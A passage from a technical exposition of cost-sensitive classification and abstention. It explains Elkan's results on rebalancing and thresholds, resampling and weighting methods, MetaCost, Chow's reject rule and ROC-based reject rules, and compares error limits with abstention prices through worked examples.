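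If the training data has already been rebalanced to reflect the costs, the decision threshold should stay at 0.5. Keeping one in nine negatives and also lowering the threshold to 0.1 counts the costs twice. The system would then make a positive decision whenever the true odds exceeded 1 to 81, as though a false negative were 81 times as bad as a false positive instead of 9 times.

### Elkan's case against rebalancing

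Having worked out how to rebalance correctly, Elkan argued that for two common families of learning algorithm it was hardly worth doing.

A Bayesian classifier learns a separate model of each class and combines them with Bayes' rule. If a developer deletes eight out of nine negatives at random, the model of the negatives stays the same, apart from noise from the smaller sample. Only the estimated base rate changes, and moving the threshold would have the same effect without losing any data. Naive Bayes gives unreliable probabilities, so resampling the data to suit a threshold of 0.5 achieves little. Elkan recommends experimenting to find the score that corresponds to the target threshold.

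A decision tree learner splits the training cases on one attribute at a time, choosing the attribute that leaves the purest groups. It measures the impurity of each group with a function that is highest when half the group is positive and lowest when the group is all one class, and then averages over the groups. Elkan's third theorem concerns impurity functions of the form [p(1 − p)]^α, where p is the share of positives in a group. The choice of attribute never depends on the base rate when α = 1/2, a criterion that Kearns and Mansour had proposed, but it can depend on it for other exponents, including α = 1, which gives the Gini index that many tree programs use.

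To see why 1/2 is special, consider the contribution of the group in which the attribute has the value a:

$$P(a)\sqrt{P(1\mid a)\,P(0\mid a)} = \sqrt{b(1-b)}\,\sqrt{P(a\mid 1)\,P(a\mid 0)}$$

The base rate b appears only in the first factor on the right. That factor is the same for every attribute, so it can't affect which attribute has the lowest total. With any other exponent, a power of P(a) remains, and P(a) depends on b.

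In an invented example, attribute A is present in half of the positives and none of the negatives, and attribute B is present in all of the positives and 45% of the negatives. If 10% of the training cases are positive, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.047 after splitting on A and 0.080 after splitting on B, so a learner using the Gini index chooses A. In a balanced training set, the averages are 0.167 and 0.155, so it chooses B. A learner using the square-root criterion chooses B with both training sets.

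C4.5 measures impurity with entropy, and under entropy the choice also switches from A to B in this example. Elkan claimed only that the effect on such criteria is usually small, because they all have a similar shape. The paper has no experiments of its own on how often rebalancing improves a real tree.

Pruning is much more sensitive to the base rate, as shown by the tree that C4.5 cuts down to a single node. Elkan recommends leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing the frequencies at its leaves, because each leaf has too few cases for its raw frequency to be reliable. If the costs are fixed, the developer can then label each leaf with the decision that has the lowest expected cost. When all the leaves below a node have the same label, the developer can replace the branch with a single leaf without changing any prediction.

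Some experiments support Elkan. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared the methods using ROC curves, which plot the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as the threshold varies. Resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix produced classifiers on the same curve in the domain where Maloof tried all three. Resampling changed the trade-off between the two errors, but moving the threshold could produce the same trade-off.

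Other evidence is less favourable. A 2001 KDnuggets note on Weiss and Provost's experiments reported that the natural class distribution generally did not give the highest accuracy, and that a ratio near 1:1 generally gave the largest area under the ROC curve. The experiments varied the ratio while holding the size of the training set fixed, which is the right comparison for a hospital that can afford to label only 1,000 scans and has to choose which ones. The results are of little use to a bank that already has a million labelled payments, because balancing the classes would mean discarding most of them. The note still favoured using as much data as possible.

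Practitioners also rebalance classes because they believe algorithms learn better from balanced data, a motive that is easy to confuse with accounting for costs. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, argued that imbalanced data is usually difficult mainly because mistakes on rare classes have very different costs from mistakes on common ones. If so, balancing the classes "because fraud is rare" has the same weakness as setting costs by class frequency.

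### When the model is too simple

Elkan's recommendation to train on the original data and move the threshold depends on good probability estimates. Dmochowski and colleagues examined what happens when a model trained by maximum likelihood, which chooses the settings that make the observed labels most probable, can't produce them. If some setting of the model gives the true probabilities, training will find it with enough data, and moving the threshold will then give the best decisions for any costs. Otherwise, the best model for one cost ratio can differ from the best model for another.

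Their illustration has two overlapping clouds of points, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically. The ideal boundary between them is curved, but the classifier can only draw straight lines. Moving its threshold shifts the line without rotating it, but the best line rotates as the costs change, by 90 degrees between the most extreme cost ratios.

Weighting the training cases lets the line turn. Each case's contribution to the likelihood is multiplied by the cost of getting that case wrong:

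$$\text{weighted loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n \ln P(y_n \mid x_n)$$

When a model is too simple to be right on every case, the weights c_n push its errors towards low-cost cases. If the costs change, the model has to be retrained. If a few high-cost cases carry most of the weight, the model may also overfit them, because the effective size of the training set is closer to the number of those cases than to the total.

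The researchers tested linear classifiers on several datasets. On two small medical datasets, with 306 and 748 cases, methods that used the costs during training did not do substantially better than moving the threshold. On two larger datasets, with about 19,000 and 33,000 cases, a method that minimized a smooth approximation of the total cost did noticeably better. Weighting did nearly as well as that method and was easier to compute, so the researchers recommended it.

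They also used a German bank's records of 1,000 loan applicants, where the profit or loss depended on the loan. Thresholding earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant and weighting earned 19.8. Weighting's advantage was statistically significant under a sign test, which is based on how often each method did better, not by how much. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since the standard errors of the two averages were 18.1 and 14.7 marks.

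These results limit Elkan's argument but do not refute it, because the classifiers were linear. A more flexible model might have estimated the probabilities well enough for a threshold to suffice, though Dmochowski and colleagues warned that such a model needs much more data, especially when the costly class is rare.

### What resampling does to probabilities

Two studies from 2026 measured the side effects of resampling. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) repeated a range of published clinical prediction tasks with and without resampling. For most tasks, resampling did not increase the area under the ROC curve, and it sometimes reduced predictive ability. It often made calibration substantially worse and raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

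Elkan's second theorem predicts some of this damage. A model trained on all the positives but only one in nine of the negatives should give a probability of 0.5 to a case whose true probability is 0.1. Multiplying the model's odds by 1/9 corrects this. Poor calibration measured before this correction is therefore a weak argument against resampling.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the correction in a comparison of two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets, where the common class was between 1.9 and 70 times as large as the rare one. The correction repaired the probabilities after random undersampling, but not after SMOTE, a popular method that creates new rare-class cases by interpolating between real ones. These synthetic cases change the distribution of the rare class, which violates the theorem's assumption, so only recalibration on real data can repair the probabilities.

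The same study nevertheless found undersampling more harmful. The harm grew steeply with class imbalance, and at 70 to 1 it came mainly from having too little data left after balancing the classes. SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly, and the study concluded that the gains in discrimination typically justified this. But the clinical study found negligible gains at best from resampling, so a developer can't assume that it will improve discrimination on a new dataset.

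### Relabelling, sampling and estimating the costs

Vanderschueren's *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* sorts cost-sensitive methods by whether costs enter before, during or after training. Moving the threshold applies costs after training. Resampling applies them before training, as does MetaCost, Pedro Domingos's 1999 method for making any classifier cost-sensitive.

MetaCost first estimates the class probabilities of each training case by bagging, which means training many copies of a classifier on random resamples of the data and combining their outputs. It then gives each training case the label with the lowest expected cost and trains a final classifier on the new labels. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a case labelled negative is relabelled positive if its estimated probability of being positive is 0.15. The University of Waikato's *Metacost*, the documentation for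 a software version, notes that bagging followed by an ordinary expected-cost decision should give similar results. MetaCost's advantage is that it produces a single classifier, which is fast and may be easy to interpret.

Its weak point is the probability estimate. If the copies only vote, the share of votes measures how much they agree, which can be far from the class probability. For example, if a person has a 5% chance of donating to a charity, nearly every copy will correctly predict that this person won't donate, and the estimated probability of a donation will be close to zero.

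In 2003, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe instead gave each training case a weight equal to the cost of misclassifying it. For a 100-dollar card payment, the wrong decision costs 22 dollars if the payment is legitimate and 120 dollars if it is fraudulent, so the weights are 22 and 120. For a 1,000-dollar payment, they are 40 and 1,020. Minimizing the ordinary error rate on the weighted data is then the same as minimizing the total cost on the original data, because each error counts in proportion to its cost.

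For algorithms that don't accept weights, the researchers kept each case with a probability proportional to its cost, so a case half as costly as the most costly one had a 50% chance of being kept. This avoids the duplicates that encourage overfitting. Because the samples can be small, the researchers trained a classifier on each of several samples and averaged the results.

*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses data from a charity's mailing campaign. Each letter cost 68 cents, and about 5% of recipients donated. If a person has a probability p of donating and would give y dollars, the charity should write when p × y is more than 0.68. The threshold for p is 6.8% for someone who would give 10 dollars and 1.7% for someone who would give 40.

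The charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave. Donors may differ from non-donors, so an estimate of gift size based on donors alone can be wrong for everyone else. Economists call this sample selection bias. The paper adapts a correction by James Heckman, using each person's estimated probability of donating as an additional input when predicting gift size.

In a companion paper, *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) kept the gift estimates fixed and varied only the probabilities. They trained on 95,412 people and measured profit on another 96,367. Writing to everyone earned $10,560. Raw naive Bayes probabilities earned only $9,531, but the same classifier earned $14,642 after a simple recalibration. Pruned C4.5 earned nothing because it predicted that nobody would donate. Giving everyone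 the same 5% probability, so that only the predicted gift mattered, earned $12,252. The raw naive Bayes scores ranked people well but still did worse than this uniform probability, because each person had a different threshold and the probabilities themselves had to be accurate.

*Mining Customer Value*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reprints the results of Zadrozny and Elkan's comparison of their direct method with MetaCost. For each person, the direct method multiplies the estimated probability of a donation, p, by the estimated amount, y, and selects that person for a mailing if the product is high enough.

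| Source of the probabilities | Profit with MetaCost | Profit with the direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed decision tree | $12,835 | $14,321 |
| Tree that ignores small leaves | $11,283 | $14,161 |
| Recalibrated naive Bayes | $14,113 | $15,094 |
| Average of the two trees | $13,284 | $14,879 |
| Average of all three | $13,515 | $15,329 |

The direct method beat MetaCost in all five comparisons. By Zadrozny and Elkan's analysis, a difference must be at least $1,090 to be statistically significant, and every difference met that threshold except the one for recalibrated naive Bayes, which was $981. One likely reason for the direct method's advantage is that MetaCost reduces each person's probability and expected gift to a yes-or-no label, then trains the final classifier on those labels. The direct method's best result was also $617 higher than the winning result in the 1998 contest that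 used the same data, but that difference is too small to be significant.

Wang and colleagues later made $20,693 on the same test set by predicting profit directly, without first estimating the probability of a donation. They argued that large donors are rare and seldom respond, so a model trained only to predict who will respond tends to overlook them. Their method sent 23,437 letters, compared with the contest winner's 56,330. The test answers became public after the contest, which may have helped later researchers, although Wang and colleagues did not use the answers in training. Even so, the result suggests that estimating p and y separately, even if both estimates are good, may not lead to the best decisions.

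### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

If the costs are fixed, a developer can choose the threshold by testing candidates on held-out cases. Suppose a false negative again costs nine times as much as a false positive, and a model gives 100 held-out cases each a 0.02 probability of being positive, but 12 of them are positive. With the theoretical threshold of 0.1, the model would label all 100 negative, at a cost of 12 × 9 = 108. Labelling them all positive would produce 88 false positives, at a cost of 88, so the threshold for this model should be below 0.02.

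*Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) automated this search. Sheng and Ling split the training data into ten parts and estimated a probability for each case using a model trained on the nine parts that did not contain it. They computed the total cost at every possible threshold and chose the one with the lowest. If two thresholds tied, they chose the one in the wider valley of the cost curve, because a small shift there would raise the cost less.

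They compared this method with others on twelve datasets, using C4.5 trees and making one error 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as costly as the other. The empirical threshold clearly beat the theoretical one on nine datasets and tied with it on one. It beat weighting on seven and lost on three, and it beat MetaCost on six and lost on three. The theoretical threshold was no better than MetaCost overall and slightly worse than weighting. Since that threshold is optimal for true probabilities, its poor results suggest that the trees' probabilities were inaccurate. Elkan had recommended that developers correct for this by smoothing the probabilities, adjusting the threshold empirically, or both.

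An empirical threshold applies to only one cost ratio and one base rate, so the held-out data must have the same proportion of positives as the cases the system will handle. If the data contain few positives, one unusual case can shift the threshold substantially. An empirical threshold also can't replace calibration when costs vary from case to case. The charity, for example, would need a different threshold for every possible gift size.

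### Which method to use

The default should be to train on the original data and compute the expected cost of each decision. This works with any number of classes and with costs that differ between cases, and it requires no retraining when costs change. It needs calibrated probabilities, so the model may need recalibration first.

If the costs are the same for every case and the model ranks cases well but gives unreliable probabilities, choosing the threshold with the lowest estimated cost on held-out data is simpler than recalibrating and may work as well. The held-out data must include enough examples of the rarer class to make the cost estimates stable.

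Weighting is worth trying when the model has to be simple, the costs are settled and there is plenty of data, including a good number of the costly cases. Sampling in proportion to cost serves the same purpose when an algorithm doesn't accept weights. MetaCost is mainly useful when you need a single readable classifier with the costs built in.

Undersampling makes sense when there are too many negatives to train on, or when labels are expensive and someone has to choose which cases to label. The developer should then correct the probabilities for the true base rate before applying a threshold. SMOTE needs a stronger justification, because no formula will correct its probabilities. Before using it, a developer should check that it lowers the total cost on untouched data by more than moving the threshold does.

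## Adding abstention at a known price

If the bank can pass a payment to an analyst, its cost matrix needs a third row. The best decision is still the row with the lowest expected cost. In his 1957 paper (reprinted with its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*), Chow designed a character reader that applied this rule. It had one channel for each possible character, which computed the expected cost of reading the signal as that character, and another channel that computed the expected cost of rejecting the signal. The machine then chose the option with the lowest expected cost. The reject row had a separate entry for each true character, so rejecting a nine could cost more than rejecting an asterisk.

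### Chow's rule

The calculation is simpler if every error costs 1, a correct prediction costs nothing and abstention always costs d. As with accuracy, the best prediction is then the most probable class, at an expected cost of one minus its probability. Abstention costs d whatever the truth is. The system should therefore predict only if

$$\max_i P(i \mid x) \;\ge\; 1-d$$

This is Chow's rule. If the costs are on some other scale, they can be converted with

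$$d = \frac{\text{cost of abstaining} - \text{cost of being right}}{\text{cost of being wrong} - \text{cost of being right}}$$

Suppose a right answer costs 0, passing the case on costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 5. Then d is 1/5, and the system should answer if its top class probability is 0.80 or more. At 0.80, answering has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as passing the case on. The expected cost of answering is 1.5 at 0.70 and 0.5 at 0.90. An exam that gives one mark for a right answer, none for a blank and minus four for a wrong answer has the same break-even point, because its costs of −1, 0 and 4 are the costs above with 1 subtracted from each.

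With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 1/2, so predicting it never has an expected cost above 1/2, and abstaining can't do better once d reaches 1/2. The third option in an earlier example was useless because it cost 6 when errors cost 10, which is a d of 0.6. With ten digits, the top probability can be as low as 1/10, so abstaining can lower the expected cost at any d below 0.9.

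Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, point out that d is also the highest chance of error the user will tolerate on a single case. This differs from a limit on the average error rate over all answered cases. With d = 0.2, the least certain answers are wrong 20% of the time, but most answers are wrong less often.

Chow also mentioned a cruder method, in which the machine rejects a signal if the second-best match is too close to the best. With two classes and correct probabilities, this amounts to the same rule. With more classes, it can reject the more reliable prediction first. Suppose one character has a top probability of 0.5 and five rivals at 0.1 each, while another has a top probability of 0.8 and one rival at 0.2. The cruder method would reject the second character first because its runner-up is closer in relative terms, even though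 that prediction has only a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for the first.

### When one error is worse than the other

Let p be the probability that a case is positive. A negative decision costs p × c_FN on average, a positive decision costs (1 − p) × c_FP, and abstention costs d. Abstention is the cheapest of the three when

$$\frac{d}{c_{FN}} \;<\; p \;<\; 1-\frac{d}{c_{FP}}$$

No probability satisfies this unless

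$$d \;<\; \frac{c_{FN}\,c_{FP}}{c_{FN}+c_{FP}}$$

The right side is the expected cost of acting at the ordinary decision threshold, where both decisions have the same expected cost. Without abstention, the expected cost is highest at this threshold, so if abstaining doesn't lower it there, it can't lower it elsewhere. When both errors cost 1, the limit is 1/2, as before.

In the earlier example, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9, so the ordinary threshold is 0.1 and the limit on d is 0.9. If d is 0.5, the system should abstain when p is between about 0.06 and 0.50.

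| Chance of being positive | Cost of "negative" | Cost of "positive" | Cost of abstaining | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | negative | negative |
| 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.50 | negative | abstain |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | positive | abstain |
| 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | positive | abstain |
| 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | positive | positive |

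Most of this interval lies above 0.1, where the system previously made positive decisions as a precaution. A hospital that adds a review step to catch missed cancers may therefore find that the step mainly prevents unnecessary biopsies. This depends on the population, though. If the disease is rare, more patients could fall between 0.06 and 0.10 than in the wider part of the interval above 0.10.

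The equal-cost version of Chow's rule does badly here. If a developer sets the system to predict whenever either class has a probability of at least 0.8, it will label a case with p = 0.15 negative, at an expected cost of 1.35, when abstaining would cost 0.50. At p = 0.7 it will abstain, although predicting positive would have an expected cost of only 0.30.

For card payments, the interval depends on the amount. The table uses Elkan's figures and assumes that an analyst charges 5 dollars and is always right.

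| Payment | Refuse above, with no analyst | Ask the analyst between | Highest fee ever worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 17% and 75% | $12 |
| $100 | 15% | 4.2% and 77% | $19 |
| $1,000 | 3.8% | 0.5% and 88% | $38 |

For a 1,000-dollar payment, a 1% chance of fraud is enough to justify the fee, but the bank should just approve a 10-dollar payment with the same chance of fraud.

### How many errors each rejection prevents

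Chow's 1970 paper found a simple relation between errors and rejections. Write t for the abstention cost, as Chow did, to keep it apart from the d of calculus. Let E be the share of all cases on which the system predicts wrongly, and R the share on which it abstains. If t falls slightly, the newly rejected cases are those whose top probability is almost exactly 1 − t. A fraction t of those predictions would have been wrong. So

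$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t, \qquad E(t) = -\int_0^t s\, dR(s)$$

The integral on the right contains only rejection rates. If the probabilities are correct, you can therefore calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without checking any answers.

Suppose there are two classes and the top probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The rejection rate is then 1 − 2t, and the integral gives an error rate of t². The last column shows selective risk, which is the error rate divided by coverage.

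| Abstention cost t | Answer if top probability is at least | Cases rejected | Wrong answers, as a share of all cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 1% | 5% |

The fourth column follows from the third. At a cutoff of 0.9 the system answers 20% of cases, which have an average error probability of 5%, so wrong answers make up 1% of all cases. Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 adds another 20% of cases, with an average error probability of 15%. This raises wrong answers by 3 percentage points, to 4% of all cases.

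The first rejections prevent the most errors. Rejecting the least certain 20% of cases prevents 45 errors per 100 rejections, but raising the rejection rate from 60% to 80% prevents only 15 per 100 additional rejections. With two classes and correct probabilities, rejection prevents at most one error for every two rejected cases on average, because each rejected prediction was at least as likely to be right as wrong.

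When a correct answer costs 0, an abstention 1 and an error 5, the best policy for this distribution is to abstain on 60% of cases. This leaves errors on 4% of all cases, so the average cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.80. Answering every case would cost 1.25 on average, and abstaining on every case would cost 1.

The choice can also be all or nothing. In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common, and each case is a single number. The first class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second between 0.5 and 2.5. They overlap between 0.5 and 1, where three eighths of all cases fall and the first class always has a probability of 2/3. If t is below 1/3, the system rejects the whole overlap and makes no errors. If t is above 1/3, it rejects nothing and gets one eighth of all cases wrong, which is three eighths times 1/3, as the relation requires. To get error and rejection rates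 in between, the system would have to reject cases from the overlap at random.

The abstention cost sets the cutoff, but the share of cases rejected also depends on how far apart the classes are. Chow gave formulas for two equally common classes that have normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If their means are two standard deviations apart and t is 0.2, the system rejects 33% of cases and lowers the error rate from 16% to 4.5%. If the means are four standard deviations apart, it rejects only 4% and lowers the error rate from 2.3% to 0.9%. A team that plans its staffing for a 4% rejection rate will have too few people if the scanner gets dirty and the classes move closer together.

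### When the probabilities are estimates

Chow suggested two practical uses for the relation. Designers can use it to estimate the error rate from rejections, which a machine can count itself, without the human inspection usually needed to find errors. They can also compare the error-reject curve predicted by a statistical model with the observed curve, and revise the model if the two differ.

The second use is sounder than the first. Without labels, the formula only averages the error probabilities the model assigns to its own answers, so an overconfident model makes the estimate too low. For the ten payments in the first table of confidence scores, the formula would give an error rate of 19%, when the actual rate is 30%. Detecting this requires some labelled cases.

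Wrong probabilities also put the cutoff in the wrong place. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto illustrate this with two overlapping classes. Near the boundary, the model overestimates the probability of the first class and underestimates that of the second. A single cutoff then accepts some predictions of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some predictions of the second that it should accept. Raising the cutoff fixes the wrong acceptances but adds to the wrong rejections. They therefore use a separate cutoff for each predicted class. In this example, a higher cutoff for the first class and a lower one for the second restore the correct reject region exactly.

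They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific cutoffs is at least as accurate as Chow's single cutoff, because the class-specific cutoffs can all be equal. Finding better values is harder. Their search starts with no rejections and repeatedly raises whichever cutoff gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, until it reaches a limit on the rejection rate, but it may miss the best combination.

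Fumera and colleagues tested class-specific cutoffs on overhead images of farmland near Feltwell in England, labelling each pixel as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They trained on 5,124 pixels and tested on 5,820. The class-specific cutoffs were more accurate than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%, both for a neural network and for a classifier that used the 21 most similar training pixels. But the researchers chose the cutoffs using the test pixels. Five adjustable cutoffs can fit the quirks of a test set more closely than Chow's single cutoff can, so the advantage on new images was probably smaller.

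Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, used the ROC curve instead, so the classifier's score doesn't have to be a probability. The system makes a negative decision below one score, a positive decision above a second, and abstains in between. Each cutoff corresponds to a point on the curve with a particular slope. If b is the base rate and abstention costs d for both classes, the slopes are

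$$m_1 = \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{d}{c_{FN}-d}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{c_{FP}-d}{d}$$

The slope of an ROC curve at a given score is the likelihood ratio for that score. Multiplying m₁ and m₂ by the odds of the base rate, b/(1 − b), gives the odds at the two ends of the abstention interval derived above. Tortorella's rule is therefore the same cost rule, but it measures the likelihood ratios on labelled data instead of taking them from the model. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) also connects Tortorella's rule to a generalized form of Chow's rule. Abstention is possible only if m₁ is less than m₂, which is the same condition on d as before.

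A curve drawn from a finite sample is jagged, so Tortorella finds the slopes on its convex hull, the tightest boundary around it with no inward dents. The two cutoffs can be found separately because the lower one affects only negative decisions and the upper one only positive decisions.

Tortorella tested the rule on a dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, with seven sets of benefits and costs. In four of them, abstention was never worthwhile. One of these four valued a correct diagnosis at 400 for a diabetic woman and 200 for a healthy one, a missed case at −50, a false alarm at −25 and abstention at −12.5. Because abstaining gives up the value of a correct diagnosis, it is 412.5 worse than a correct decision for a diabetic woman, while missing her diabetes is 450 worse.

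The other three settings reduced the value of a correct diagnosis to 50 or 25 and increased the penalty for errors. This table gives the results on the test patients.

| Missed case / false alarm | Share of patients rejected | Average utility without abstention | Average utility with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 / −50 | 17% | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| −200 / −100 | 49% | −7.2 | −3.9 |
| −400 / −200 | 62% | −40.0 | −10.7 |

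The figures in the last column differ from the published ones (16.1, −4.0 and −26.1). The published figures add the results for diabetic and healthy women without weighting them by how common each group is, although Tortorella's formula includes the weights. With the weights included, abstention helped in the two harsher settings and did harm in the mildest, where the rule abstained only on scores between 0.20 and 0.25. Tortorella divided the roughly 154 women left after training between drawing the curve and testing the rule. With so few patients, a narrow interval can easily be in the wrong place.

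As with ordinary decision thresholds, tuning the cutoffs is suitable when costs are stable, and recalibrating the probabilities is suitable when costs change or differ between cases. Either method should use labelled data that is separate from the final test data.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

In *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) write that a classifier may need to abstain because the classes overlap or because some classes were not known in advance. Chow's rule deals only with overlap.

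Suppose two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions with averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 0 is ambiguous because both classes have a probability of 1/2, so Chow's rule rejects it at any d below 1/2. A case at 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer average and almost certainly belongs to neither class. But it is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times more likely under the nearer class than under the other. Its top class probability is therefore above 0.99999999, and Chow's rule accepts it at practically any d.

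This happens because class probabilities cover only the known classes and must add up to one. A cheque reader with classes only for numerals and a few symbols must divide all its probability among them, even when the input is a coffee stain. Better calibration on ordinary cheques won't help, since those cheques contain no examples of the problem.

The ROC rule doesn't solve this problem either. Tortorella mentions samples very different from the training data as a reason to want a reject option, but the rule still accepts such a sample if its score is high or low enough.

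A separate check can reject cases that would be rare under every known class. In the example, it would catch the case at 10 but miss the one at 0, where cases are common, so a system needs both checks. In principle, a single calculation could cover both. Let u be the probability that a case belongs to none of the known classes, and count any answer to such a case as an error. The chance that the top answer is right is then (1 − u) times its probability among the known classes. If that probability is 0.99 and u is 0.3, the answer has a 69% chance of being right, so at costs of 0, 1 and 5 the system should pass the case on. However, u is hard to estimate for things that nobody has collected examples of.

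The distinction also affects what to do with a rejected case. An ambiguous payment may need more information, for example from a call to the customer. An unfamiliar one may need someone who can recognize a new type of fraud. Enough unfamiliar payments would justify adding a class and retraining the model.

### Why the price of abstention varies

Bartlett and Wegkamp insist that d should be known in advance. In medicine, they say, it often consists of measurable costs for further tests and perhaps a delay in treatment. Even when these can be measured, they are rarely the same for every patient.

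Delay usually does more harm to someone who is ill, so abstaining can cost more when the patient is sick. In the earlier case, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9. If abstention costs 0.3 for a healthy patient and 2 for a sick one, the system should abstain when the probability of illness is between about 4% and 26%, instead of between 6% and 50%. Above 26%, treating the patient immediately has a lower expected cost than waiting for a second opinion.

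The cost of abstaining also depends on who handles the case next. Chow had in mind a rescan or a manual inspection, and Tortorella had in mind classification by another system. Any of these can be wrong. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, an abstention 1 and an error 5, and the reviewer is wrong on a fraction r of the cases passed on. Abstaining then costs 1 + 5r on average, and the cutoff for answering falls from 0.80 to 0.80 − r. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers it to 0.70. With two classes, a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time isn't worth consulting, because the cutoff falls to 0.50 and the more likely class always has at least that probability.

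The relevant error rate is the reviewer's rate on rejected cases, which may be much higher than on ordinary ones. If two classes look identical in the available data, a reviewer can do better than a model with correct probabilities only by knowing something the model doesn't. Otherwise, passing the case on only adds the fee. Some systems learn which cases a particular reviewer handles better, but a single value of d can't represent those differences.

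Fumera and colleagues note that handling a high rate of rejections usually takes too much time. Suppose 1,000 cases a day arrive with the evenly spread probabilities in the earlier table. If a correct answer costs 0, an abstention 1 and an error 5, the system should pass on 600 of them. If the reviewers can handle only 200, it should send them the 200 least certain cases and answer the rest. This puts the cutoff at 0.60, where it would be if abstention cost 2.

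Chow's relation gives the value of extra review capacity. At a cutoff of 0.60, one more review would prevent 0.4 errors on average, which is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so hiring is worthwhile if each additional review costs less than 2. On a quiet day, when salaried reviewers have nothing else to do, the true price of another review may be close to zero, and the system should abstain much more often than it does at its usual cutoff.

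## Abstaining to meet an error limit

A hospital may not know what it costs to send a scan to a second radiologist, but still require that at most 2% of its automatic reports be wrong. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three ways to specify an abstaining classifier, each with a single number for the user to set.

| The user sets | The system then |
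|---|---|
| A price for each abstention | minimizes the average cost of errors and abstentions |
| A limit on selective risk | answers as many cases as it can within the limit |
| A minimum coverage | makes selective risk as low as it can at that coverage |

Chow's rule solves the version with a penalty for abstaining. The other two are useful when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as missed tumours and hours of a radiologist's time.

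### One form of rule for all three

Franc and colleagues proved that if the class probabilities are known, all three problems have solutions of the same form. The system picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss, r(x), just as it would without the option to abstain. If every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The system answers when r(x) is below a cutoff, abstains when r(x) is above it, and answers with some fixed probability when r(x) is exactly at the cutoff.

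Under a 5% error limit, answering a case with a 1% chance of error leaves 4 points of room for riskier cases, and answering one with a 12% chance uses up 7. To answer as many cases as possible, the system should therefore start with the safest and continue until the average chance of error among answered cases reaches 5%. The chance of error at which it stops is the cutoff. With a minimum coverage, it also starts with the safest cases but stops when it has answered enough.

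In Chow's example of two overlapping classes, five eighths of the cases are certain and each of the others has a 1/3 chance of error. To maximize coverage under a 5% error limit, the system has to answer about 29% of the ambiguous cases, chosen at random. This raises coverage from 62.5% to 73.5% and selective risk from zero to the 5% limit. If each abstention instead carries a fixed penalty, the system doesn't need to randomize, because answering and abstaining have the same expected loss at the cutoff.

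Such ties are rare when scores vary continuously but common with coarse scores, such as the number of times a model gives the same answer in ten attempts. A hospital might still accept lower coverage to avoid randomly treating scans with the same score differently.

A score that ranks cases well is enough to meet an error limit or a minimum coverage, because we can set the cutoff using labelled data. Directly applying a penalty for abstaining requires the value of r(x) itself.

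### A limit is not a price

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of 0.2, and the chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, as in the earlier table of Chow's error-reject relation.

| Policy | Answers if the chance of error is at most | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Always abstain | – | 0% | – | 0.20 |
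| Price of 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Limit of 20% | 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |

Under the 20% limit, half of the answered cases have a chance of error between 0.2 and 0.4, so answering them has a higher expected loss than abstaining. This extra loss cancels the gain on the safer cases, so the system answers four cases in five but does no better than one that never answers.

This bears on a claim by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, that the optimal limit on selective risk is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. Kotte defines expected utility as

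$$U = -c_{\text{error}}\,P(\text{error}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}) - c_{\text{abstain}}\,P(\text{abstain})$$

If the system's error rate reaches the limit, P(error | answer) equals c_abstain/c_error. Substituting this gives U = −c_abstain, which is the utility of always abstaining, so the claim is wrong. The ratio is the right limit on the chance of error in each case, as Bartlett and Wegkamp described it, but it is too loose as a limit on the average over answered cases. In the example, the average should be limited to 10%.

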